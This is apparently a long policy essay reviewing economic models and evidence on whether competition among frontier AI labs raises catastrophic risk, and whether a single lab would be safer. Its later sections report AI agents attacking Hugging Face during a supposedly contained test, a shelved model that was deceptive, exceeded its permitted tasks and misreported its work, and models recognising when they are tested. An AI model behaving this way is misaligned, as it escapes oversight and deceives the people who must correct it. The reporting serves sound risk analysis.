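An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might do this. Suppose whoever builds AGI first gains 100 if it goes well, everyone loses 100 if it goes badly, and it goes badly 60% of the time. Winning the race is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. Losing is worth −60, because the rival's AGI is just as dangerous and the loser gets no prize. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each prefers winning to losing. Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She argues that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate".

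*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, treating the race as a series of investment decisions under uncertainty. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This contradicts the usual logic of nuclear deterrence, where a larger shared catastrophe makes both sides more careful. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could still deter unsafe deployment.

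The critical number also determines how extra resources affect risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. According to UChicago Harris, they can also make it safer, especially when there are few firms, because a firm under less pressure puts some of the extra into safety. With many firms, more resources increase the risk. Compute limits are therefore a poor tool when there are two or three labs and a better one when there are ten. A merger has two possible benefits, since it leaves fewer rivals and gives each remaining firm more resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation, like binding promises to go slowly and a cautious public project, improves welfare in some environments.

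### How much danger justifies a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much danger a lab must expect to avoid before it will accept a month's delay. The paper considers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research and divides the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. If every lab puts 50% into capability research, the period takes 18 months. Halving that share adds only four months, because compute doubles every six months and a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

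Danger comes both from having powerful models in use and from training stronger ones. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. An extra month therefore has a benefit, since the lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability, and a cost, since it spends longer exposed to the models it already has. At the 50% share, the extra knowledge removes about 11 percentage points of hazard and the extra exposure adds just under 3, for a net saving of 8.3. (Hazard is a rate that adds up over time. A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means 75%.)

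The case for delay depends entirely on that knowledge. If safety made no progress over time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the risk, and neither rivals nor a single decision-maker in the model would slow down.

A competing lab accepts a month's delay only if the hazard saved exceeds

Nr + c(N − 1)p.

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses when its payoff comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
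- c is the contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize. The value is 7.5% per month, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.
- p is the prize share, the part of the industry's future value that only the winner gets. The value is 0.5, and each lab that survives keeps an equal part of the rest.

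With three labs, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected gain by 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning, or 2.75% in all. If only one lab slows down, the total hazard falls by a third as much as it would if all three did. A lab will therefore delay on its own only if the safety benefit of a month's delay by all three would be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A common rule that delays all three together leaves their odds of winning unchanged, so the safety benefit only has to outweigh the 0.25% lost to discounting, which is one thirty-third of the threshold for a lab acting alone.

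| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two competing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% is an input to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan scaled the hazard to match it. Gan also assumed that three labs would put half their compute into capability research, and chose the contest sensitivity that produces this split. The model shows how the risk changes from that starting point when the number of labs or the rules change.

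Gan also reports a case that starts from 25%. Competing labs then accept a month's delay if it saves 1.7% of hazard, seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no value of c makes three labs choose the 50% share. They would go faster than that even with no prize for being first, because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for an AI catastrophe, so someone who shares their view should put little weight on the exact numbers in the table. (Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, however, and the figure for such a takeoff should be higher.)

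To reach the low risk under a common rule, labs would also have to put almost no compute into capability research for nearly six years. If the rule can add only a year of delay, most of the benefit disappears. Even the 6% reflects only what is best for the labs' owners, since the model leaves out the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

### What the number of labs changes

In Gan's model, a single lab behaves exactly as several labs do under a rule that binds them all. With N = 1, the formula gives r, or 0.25%. In this model, a merger is therefore no safer than such a rule.

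In the model, each lab's compute stays the same when others join or leave, so going from three labs to one removes two thirds of the industry's chips. A merged lab that kept all the chips would still finish at the same time as the single lab. Research speed depends on the amount of compute used, and the merged lab would choose to put a third as large a share of its chips into research. This assumes that the lab cares only about the eventual payoff. A real lab might find it hard to keep so much spare compute out of research for years.

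The model also leaves out foreign labs. As a rough adjustment, suppose one equally capable Chinese lab joins the race. Merging the three American labs would then reduce the number of competitors from four to two and the risk from 81% to 53%. A worldwide project or a worldwide rule would reduce the risk to 6%.

Gan's main version assumes that the labs share a fixed amount of danger, so three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous than one. In another version, each added lab brings its own danger. The hurdle is then highest with three labs, and a fourth would make each lab slightly more willing to wait. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

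Rules about safety work reduce risk much less than a limit on speed does. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%, the labs respond by moving the rest of their compute into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it falls to 4%. Labs also offset part of the gain if safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but labs speed up and it ends at 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which asks companies for audits but doesn't limit their speed, would leave the hurdle unchanged.

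One careful lab doesn't lower the risk much either. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their share of capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what it would be if all three slowed to that pace.

UChicago Harris is more optimistic about such examples and says competitors should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one lab does if the prize is large enough, but speed up if it is smaller. The values in the table are exactly on the boundary between the two, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. Evidence on how rivals have responded to real delays would help more than further modelling.

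### Why publishing everything would slow the race

Gan finds an extreme case in which spillover makes the race safer, although earlier sections treated leaks as a danger to national security or a drain on the incentive to do research. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, the labs always have the same capabilities, so none can improve its odds of winning by working faster. Each lab's research also makes every other lab's models more capable, so a lab that slows down reduces the danger from all of them. The hurdle for a month's delay drops from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

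Both effects matter. Even if a lottery decided which lab won the prize, labs that kept their findings to themselves would still underestimate the danger, and the risk would be 12% instead of 6%.

In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes its findings late keeps a head start. With Gan's value for c, a four-month lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 40%, so much of the contest would remain under the delays now common between labs. Labs can also keep some research private, and each would like the others to publish while it does not. Foreign labs can read what American labs publish without publishing their own work. They would catch up quickly and could then pull ahead, which would bring back the race that publication was supposed to end.

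Gan's result also depends on labs caring only about the eventual payoff. In the model, labs that learn more from each other do less research. Real labs earn money from each improvement, so they might instead use each other's findings to go faster. The model also counts only the danger from the labs themselves, but anyone with enough chips could use published methods.

A merger has some of the same advantages without exposing findings to foreign readers, because teams inside one lab can share everything immediately and don't compete with each other commercially. That works only if the merged lab shares its findings internally, which strict compartments would prevent. For separate labs, the result means that stopping all leaks between domestic competitors would slow progress and also reduce safety, because a lab gains more from working faster when its lead is more secure.

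### When two rivals restrain themselves

In most of the models so far, labs choose only once. Real labs watch each other for years, and a lab that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement.

The model has two firms, and each chooses its development speed at every moment, between zero and a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, b, with its rival's. Development costs nothing and the number of firms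 is fixed, so the model has no pool of resources to divide.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up the danger of racing from the safety limit onwards. The last column uses a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

| What the firms do | Effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 |
| Race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
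| Restrain themselves | Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 |

When the risk of disaster is low, each firm earns more by racing than by holding back, even after allowing for disaster, so mutual restraint cannot last. When the risk is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going, because the leader's model creates the danger. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down chooses to race, even though slowing to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up, and then racing again, would reduce the leader's value by only about 1.5%.

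This conflicts with the earlier models, in which firms race even when catastrophe is likely. In the two-firm model, the leader can reduce the danger on its own and see whether its rival follows, whereas in the fixed-pool model, if one lab holds back, another builds the dangerous system anyway. The fixed-pool assumption becomes more realistic as more labs near the frontier, because a pause by any one of them removes less of the risk. This suggests that going from five labs to two could improve safety a lot, even if the number never falls to one.

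This restraint depends on the firms starting level, with capabilities close to what safety research can handle. If capabilities are already far beyond that point, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it keeps racing. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and when firms are more patient.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's newest model stays secret until its release six months later. At g = 0.5, a firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it can't take the lead back. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range of hazard, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is very high, restraint survives any delay. Such delays are realistic, since OpenAI kept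 its work on reasoning models secret for at least ten months. The firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, report on what they have built but not released.

This is the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing more about rivals raised the danger. Each team in the 2013 model chooses only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can only respond by cutting safety. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. AI labs make repeated decisions, so the newer model fits them better during most of a race. The 2013 model may fit the end of the race better if the labs expect whoever finishes first to win permanently.

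*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing a technology for good but cannot pause. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but never past a fixed limit. Applying the paper's formulas to one of its examples gives a stopping point of about 1.9 for the monopolist and a limit of about 3.5 for the rivals, on a scale where technology advances by one unit per unit of time. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, because the first to stop falls behind before the other finds out. Both also race until disaster if each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops.

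Merging two firms would remove this problem between them. The problem would remain between a national project and a foreign one, and could get worse if the national project also became more secretive.

### Releasing too early and waiting too long

A lab can also take risks by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that have already developed their models. Each can release now, or test first and release in the next period. An early release gives the firm a larger market share later, perhaps because its users provide data for improving the model or find it hard to switch.

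Suppose the market is worth $100 million a period, an unsafe model costs its seller $275 million in damages, and each model has a 30% chance of being unsafe. Testing would show for certain whether a model is unsafe. Releasing now earns an expected $70 million and costs an expected $82.5 million, a net loss of $12.5 million. Firms that cooperated would therefore test first.

Now suppose a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market in the next period instead of 50%. This advantage is worth $20 million, but only if both models are safe, because otherwise the two firms don't compete in that period. If the models share the same flaws, both are safe 70% of the time, so the advantage is worth $14 million on average. That exceeds the expected loss from releasing early, so each firm does so whatever the other does. If their flaws are unrelated, both are safe only 49% of the time, and the advantage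 is worth $9.8 million on average. Neither firm would then release early alone. But if one does, the other follows, because sharing the first-period market cuts its expected loss from $12.5 million to $6.25 million.

Similar technology therefore makes hasty releases more likely, and nearly all leading AI models use the same basic design. But when testing is poor, similarity can also delay releases. Each firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own model is safe, so each would like the other to go first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the two firms would earn more together if both released early and learned from it. They also assume that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe model by withdrawing it, which fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than an AI system that escapes human control.

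A merged firm would avoid both mistakes from its owners' point of view, but not necessarily from society's. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist releases at the right time only if it is liable for a particular share of the harm. For example, if customers gain as much from a safe model as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the total harm from an unsafe one. If it pays less, it releases too early. No company could pay half the cost of a global catastrophe, so a single private lab would still take too much risk.

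### Where the models agree and what they leave out

In all these models, labs share the danger and compete for the reward, and in most they take more risk than they would if they decided together. That conclusion is fairly reliable if being first is valuable and safety improves with time. It is weaker if customers switch easily to whichever AI model is best, because a head start then brings in money for a few months but doesn't decide who leads in the end.

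The conclusion that a merger makes AI safer is less well supported. Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explicitly divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, which a fair comparison of one lab with several requires. In the other models, either every lab has its own resources or there are always two firms. Most also leave out foreign competitors, although Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model could describe the United States and China as well as two companies.

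None of these models accounts for the possibility that different labs make different safety discoveries. If several teams would discover more than one, a merger might slow safety research down. Gan's figures suggest that this slowdown would matter less than the race. Making safety research a quarter less productive raises the risk under a common rule from 5.8% to 7.4%, compared with 75% for three competing labs. But the model treats safety research as a steady accumulation of knowledge. If avoiding a catastrophe depends on a single idea that one lab might miss, losing the other teams could be much more serious.

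The largest omission from these models is a badly run monopoly. Their single lab understands the danger, wants to avoid it and is under no pressure to hurry. A real lab could have an overconfident leader, ignore its own safety staff or face a government that wants military results quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the single lab goes as fast as three competing ones would. With Gan's figures, its overall risk is then about 20% instead of 6%. That is still far below the 75% for an unrestrained race, but several labs under a common rule with a 20% chance of collapsing would face the same overall risk. The safer of these two arrangements is the one less likely to fail. If a single lab started to fail, there would be no cautious competitor whose behavior would reveal it.

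## How labs treat safety under competition, and what a single lab would change

Models of racing predict that close rivals take more risks. There is less evidence on whether people and companies actually do, and it comes from a game, the work of biologists and a few public decisions by AI labs.

### A race game played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in 172 pairs. Each player acted for a company in a technology race. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the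 prize.

An Unsafe choice also earned at least 2 points immediately, compared with at most 1 for a Safe choice. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

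These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than a careful rival. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even with the 90% maximum. Choosing Unsafe every time against the same rival earns about 12 points on average.

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the results didn't support it. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict Unsafe choices.

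The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the strongest was that players tended to copy each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite effect, that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, both the copying and the effect of being behind narrowly missed significance.

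Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. Unsafe choices paid more in each round, so some people may simply have wanted the points. The group with the 10% maximum is also hard to compare with the others, because the researchers added it later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Players risked only their own bonus, whereas an AI lab can also harm people outside the race. The copying is still worth taking seriously, because it matches what people do in many other repeated games. Players were also more likely to choose Safe when their rival had just done so.

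### Rushed science

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied competition among scientists with careers at stake. They used data from the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each structure has objective quality scores, such as the level of detail the experiment could detect, so researchers can measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

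Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as how many papers already existed about the protein. Teams were 60% more likely to race to finish structures at the 90th percentile of potential than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

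Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, since important proteins might just be harder to work on, but the results barely changed. They also found that the link between high potential and low quality was weaker in structural-genomics groups, which receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with over 80% of other scientists' structures. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were told that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

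This is stronger evidence than the game provides that competition itself leads people to cut corners. The structural-genomics groups are also the closest parallel to a public AI project, and their record suggests that changing what researchers are rewarded for can reduce rushing. But there were several of these groups, so their record doesn't support having only one lab.

Other teams eventually restored most of the lost quality by redoing the work. This was wasteful, because improving a structure usually takes a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such repairs since 1971. An AI lab that rushes, however, could make a mistake that no one can repair.

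Scientists also think coming second is catastrophic when it probably isn't, Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). AI labs may make the same mistake, although a lab that loses its customers or investors is worse off than a biologist whose paper comes out second.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Leading AI labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will use. Two labs have made parts of their frameworks depend on what other labs do.

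OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but it doesn't show that the company lowered them.

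Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In the new version of its framework, it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models, whatever other labs did, if it couldn't make them acceptably safe. The reason, according to a later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful lab pauses and others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The table shows when Anthropic now commits to a delay. In the table, "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

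| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
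| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three because none of them covers that case, which is also the one that worries people most about racing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where it hasn't committed to do so, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

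Competition clearly contributed to the change, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. It gave other reasons too. Firstpost quotes the company as saying that governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and the policy describes the old lists of required protections as too rigid. A company that wanted to move faster to make money would also have good reason to blame its rivals.

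Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as giving up on hard commitments, but praises Anthropic for admitting it openly. In exchange, Anthropic added some duties, including regular public risk reports and review by outside experts. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company has trained or released any model that the old promise would have stopped.

The evidence about testing time is weaker. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition may be the reason, but OpenAI had also begun to automate its tests because it was improving its models more often, and automation can make a review shorter without making it less thorough. In October 2024, Anthropic began to let up to six months of improvements to a model accumulate before a full reassessment, instead of three. It said that the shorter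 interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. Neither change is good evidence of a race unless the tests are shown to have got worse.

### When OpenAI slowed down

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was meant to be contained. The next month, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of models at that level, so the company slowed work on Astra and stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules.

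OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

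In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. The news came on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release something.

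Competition didn't force OpenAI to release a model that had failed its tests, but it is harder to say why the company held the model back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists several other pressures. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from releasing models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. OpenAI's chief executive had publicly called for slower development earlier that month. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have withheld it for purely commercial reasons.

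The delay also set OpenAI back fairly little. It planned to train the same base model further, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The leading three labs were within about six weeks of each other in October, so a lab that pauses for two weeks loses some of its position but can still compete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases in general. If OpenAI keeps to them when they delay a release by six months rather than a few weeks, that will be much better evidence against the racing models.

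OpenAI's slowdown followed a public accident, while Anthropic weakened its promise before any rival had forced it to. This suggests that visible harm may affect how careful labs are about as much as competition does. If so, labs might take too little care over dangers that have not yet caused an accident, whether there is one lab or several.

### The race to the top

Competition can also improve safety. According to Forethought, competing labs might look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand helps only if customers can tell which products are safer.

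Labs have checked each other's models in a few cases. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. But this was a cooperative trial, and the public was already using the models. OpenAI also works with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to understand how people might misuse AI for hacking. A merged lab could share such knowledge more easily, but it would lack a competitor's interest in finding embarrassing faults.

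Labs have a better record on publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023, and other labs followed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) notes that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One lab's voluntary step may therefore have helped produce rules for all of them, and a single lab would have had less reason to take that step.

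Governments had also pressed for these documents, so rivalry was not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Weaker standards can spread in the same way as stronger ones. In 2025 OpenAI made its requirements depend partly on what competitors do, and Anthropic did the same in 2026, although there is no evidence that Anthropic copied the idea.

Customers can reward safety when they can see safety failures. A company that lets an AI agent use its files will quickly find out if the agent deletes things without permission, and can switch suppliers. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of this kind, so its cancellation is as consistent with a race to the top as with OpenAI's own explanation. But customers can't see whether a model would help a terrorist or deceive its developers in a rare situation. Even the labs find this hard to check, because models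 increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report. Competition is therefore likely to make AI more reliable in daily use but do much less to prevent rare disasters, whose victims would mostly not be the customers.

### Outside experts and customers

A single lab would remove the pressure to beat domestic rivals, along with anything those rivals do to keep it honest.

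People who know how to train a frontier model are best able to notice when another lab has done it badly. If there were only one lab, nearly all of them would work there. A government could appoint inspectors, but they would have to come from the lab or learn from it, and after a few years away their knowledge would be out of date. Employees who disagreed with the leadership would also have nowhere else to do the same work, whereas Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and start a competitor.

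This kind of scrutiny requires a second team with the skill to judge the work and something to gain from finding a mistake. The teams don't have to be at private companies, since Los Alamos and Livermore both belonged to the government when Los Alamos exposed the flaw in Livermore's x-ray laser.

Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, where someone at a lab trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. With a single lab, fewer independent experts would be able to discover this. Rival labs are an imperfect defence, since they can usually only send questions to a released model, and a hidden loyalty might show itself only in rare circumstances. They have no access to models that a lab uses only internally.

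With a single lab, customers could not switch to a competitor's models. Competition gives labs a strong reason to sell better models sooner, to more people and for less money, that a single lab would lack. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but they would all depend on the same underlying models, so changing supplier wouldn't help customers avoid a shared flaw.

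### Racing without domestic rivals

A national project could still race against a foreign one. The two-player game resembles two national projects more closely than today's five American labs and their Chinese competitors. If national projects copy each other as the players did, a careless step by one would make the other more careless, though visible restraint by one might also lead the other to show restraint.

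Even if a merger lengthened the American lead, the project might not use that lead to slow down. Forethought points out that the usual reason for a national project is to beat China, and leaders who had justified the project that way might find it politically difficult to stop. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

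Teams within the project could also race each other for chips, promotion or credit. The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed even though they weren't competing for profit. A manager can settle rivalry within a lab more easily than a government can settle rivalry between companies, because the manager controls the budget and can order a team to stop, but this helps only if the manager wants to slow down.

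### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to a single lab is that its leaders could gain too much power if it succeeded. Forethought expects AI to become so powerful that whoever controls the best systems would control much else. Several labs would divide that power, whereas a single lab would have more resources than any of them, no competitor to restrain it and less reason to give others access to its models. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president has time to work closely with one project but not with six.

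A single lab could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Competing labs have to sell their newest models to keep up, so other people soon get systems nearly as good as the labs' own. A single lab could keep its best models to itself, and a few people who controlled them might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse illegal orders. The danger exists even if the lab's leaders start with good intentions, because powerful people who no longer need anyone's cooperation tend to hear fewer objections, and a very powerful institution attracts people who want power. Even if the leaders behaved well, everyone else would depend on them to keep doing so.

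A government could limit the project by requiring the lab to disclose what its models can do, forbidding it to lobby or own media companies, and restricting it to pre-training and safety testing while private firms do the rest. Hadshar and Davidson consider such limits weaker than competition because they are matters of policy. The limits work only if someone is strong enough to enforce them, whereas a lab that ignores its competitors loses money. An international project would spread control among governments, which helps, but ordinary citizens might have little say in it.

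How much weight this objection deserves depends partly on how dangerous AI is in other ways. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%. Suppose that chance is 9% and a merger would reduce it by a third, to 6%. The merger would then be a bad bargain if it made dictatorship 5 percentage points more likely. If the chance were 75%, as in Gan's main example, the same proportional cut would save 25 points and the merger would look much better. (This treats the two outcomes as equally bad, and some people would not.)

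A common reply is that power will become concentrated anyway. Training may become so expensive that only one lab can afford it, the first lab to automate AI research may leave the others behind, or the government may take over for reasons of national security. If any of these is inevitable, carefully designing a single project now would be better than ending up with one by accident.

Forethought doubts that a single lab is inevitable. Rising costs lead to fewer labs, but two can survive if the market brings in more than twice what it costs to develop a frontier model. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and a government can be closely involved without merging the labs. To stop a leader from pulling away, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If a lab's compute quadruples each year and its methods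 become ten times as efficient, a tenth of the effective compute is about seven and a half months of progress. That is longer than the current gaps between leading labs, so the rule would matter only if one lab got much further ahead. The rule would also give more people access to dangerous models.

Another reply is that one project is easier to oversee. A legislature could question one director and station inspectors in one organisation, and it would be clear who was responsible when something went wrong. With five labs, a regulator has to understand five sets of systems, and each lab can say that the others made it hurry. Having one project is an advantage if the overseer is independent, but a government that owns the only lab is partly overseeing itself, and it may be reluctant to stop a project on which its military and economy depend. With several labs, a regulator can close one and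 leave the others running. It can also compare their reports, and so can reject one lab's claim that a safeguard is impossible if another lab already uses it.

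## A worked comparison of one lab and three

The formula below compares one lab's gain from pooled compute with several labs' gains from variety and from each other's leaks. It is an illustration made up for this comparison, and several of its inputs are guesses.

### The formula

Give a single lab with all the compute a speed of 1. If N equal labs divide the same compute, each advances at a speed of

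q × (1/N)^e × [1 + s(1 − o)(N − 1)].

- N is the number of labs.
- e is the return to compute, which is how strongly research speeds up when a lab gets more compute and the staff to match. At e = 1, a lab with a third of the compute works at a third of the speed. At e = 0.5, it works at 0.58, the square root of a third.
- s is the share of a rival's findings that a lab receives in time to use them.
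- o is the overlap between labs. A lab gains nothing by receiving a finding that it has already made.
- q is the quality of management at the separate labs relative to the single lab, and 1 means equally good.

If three labs have e = 0.5, s = 0.8, o = 0.5 and q = 1, each would advance at a speed of 0.58 alone. Each lab receives 80% of what a rival finds, and half of that is new to it, so each rival adds 40% to its speed. With two rivals, its speed is 0.58 × 1.8, or 1.04.

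The table gives the speed of three labs for different returns to compute. Secretive labs have s = 0.2 and o = 0.5, leaky labs have s = 0.8 and o = 0.5, and leaky, varied labs have s = 0.8 and o = 0.3.

| Return to compute, e | Secretive labs | Leaky labs | Leaky, varied labs | s(1 − o) needed to match one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
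| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The last column comes from setting the speed to 1 with q = 1, which gives

s(1 − o) = (N^e − 1)/(N − 1).

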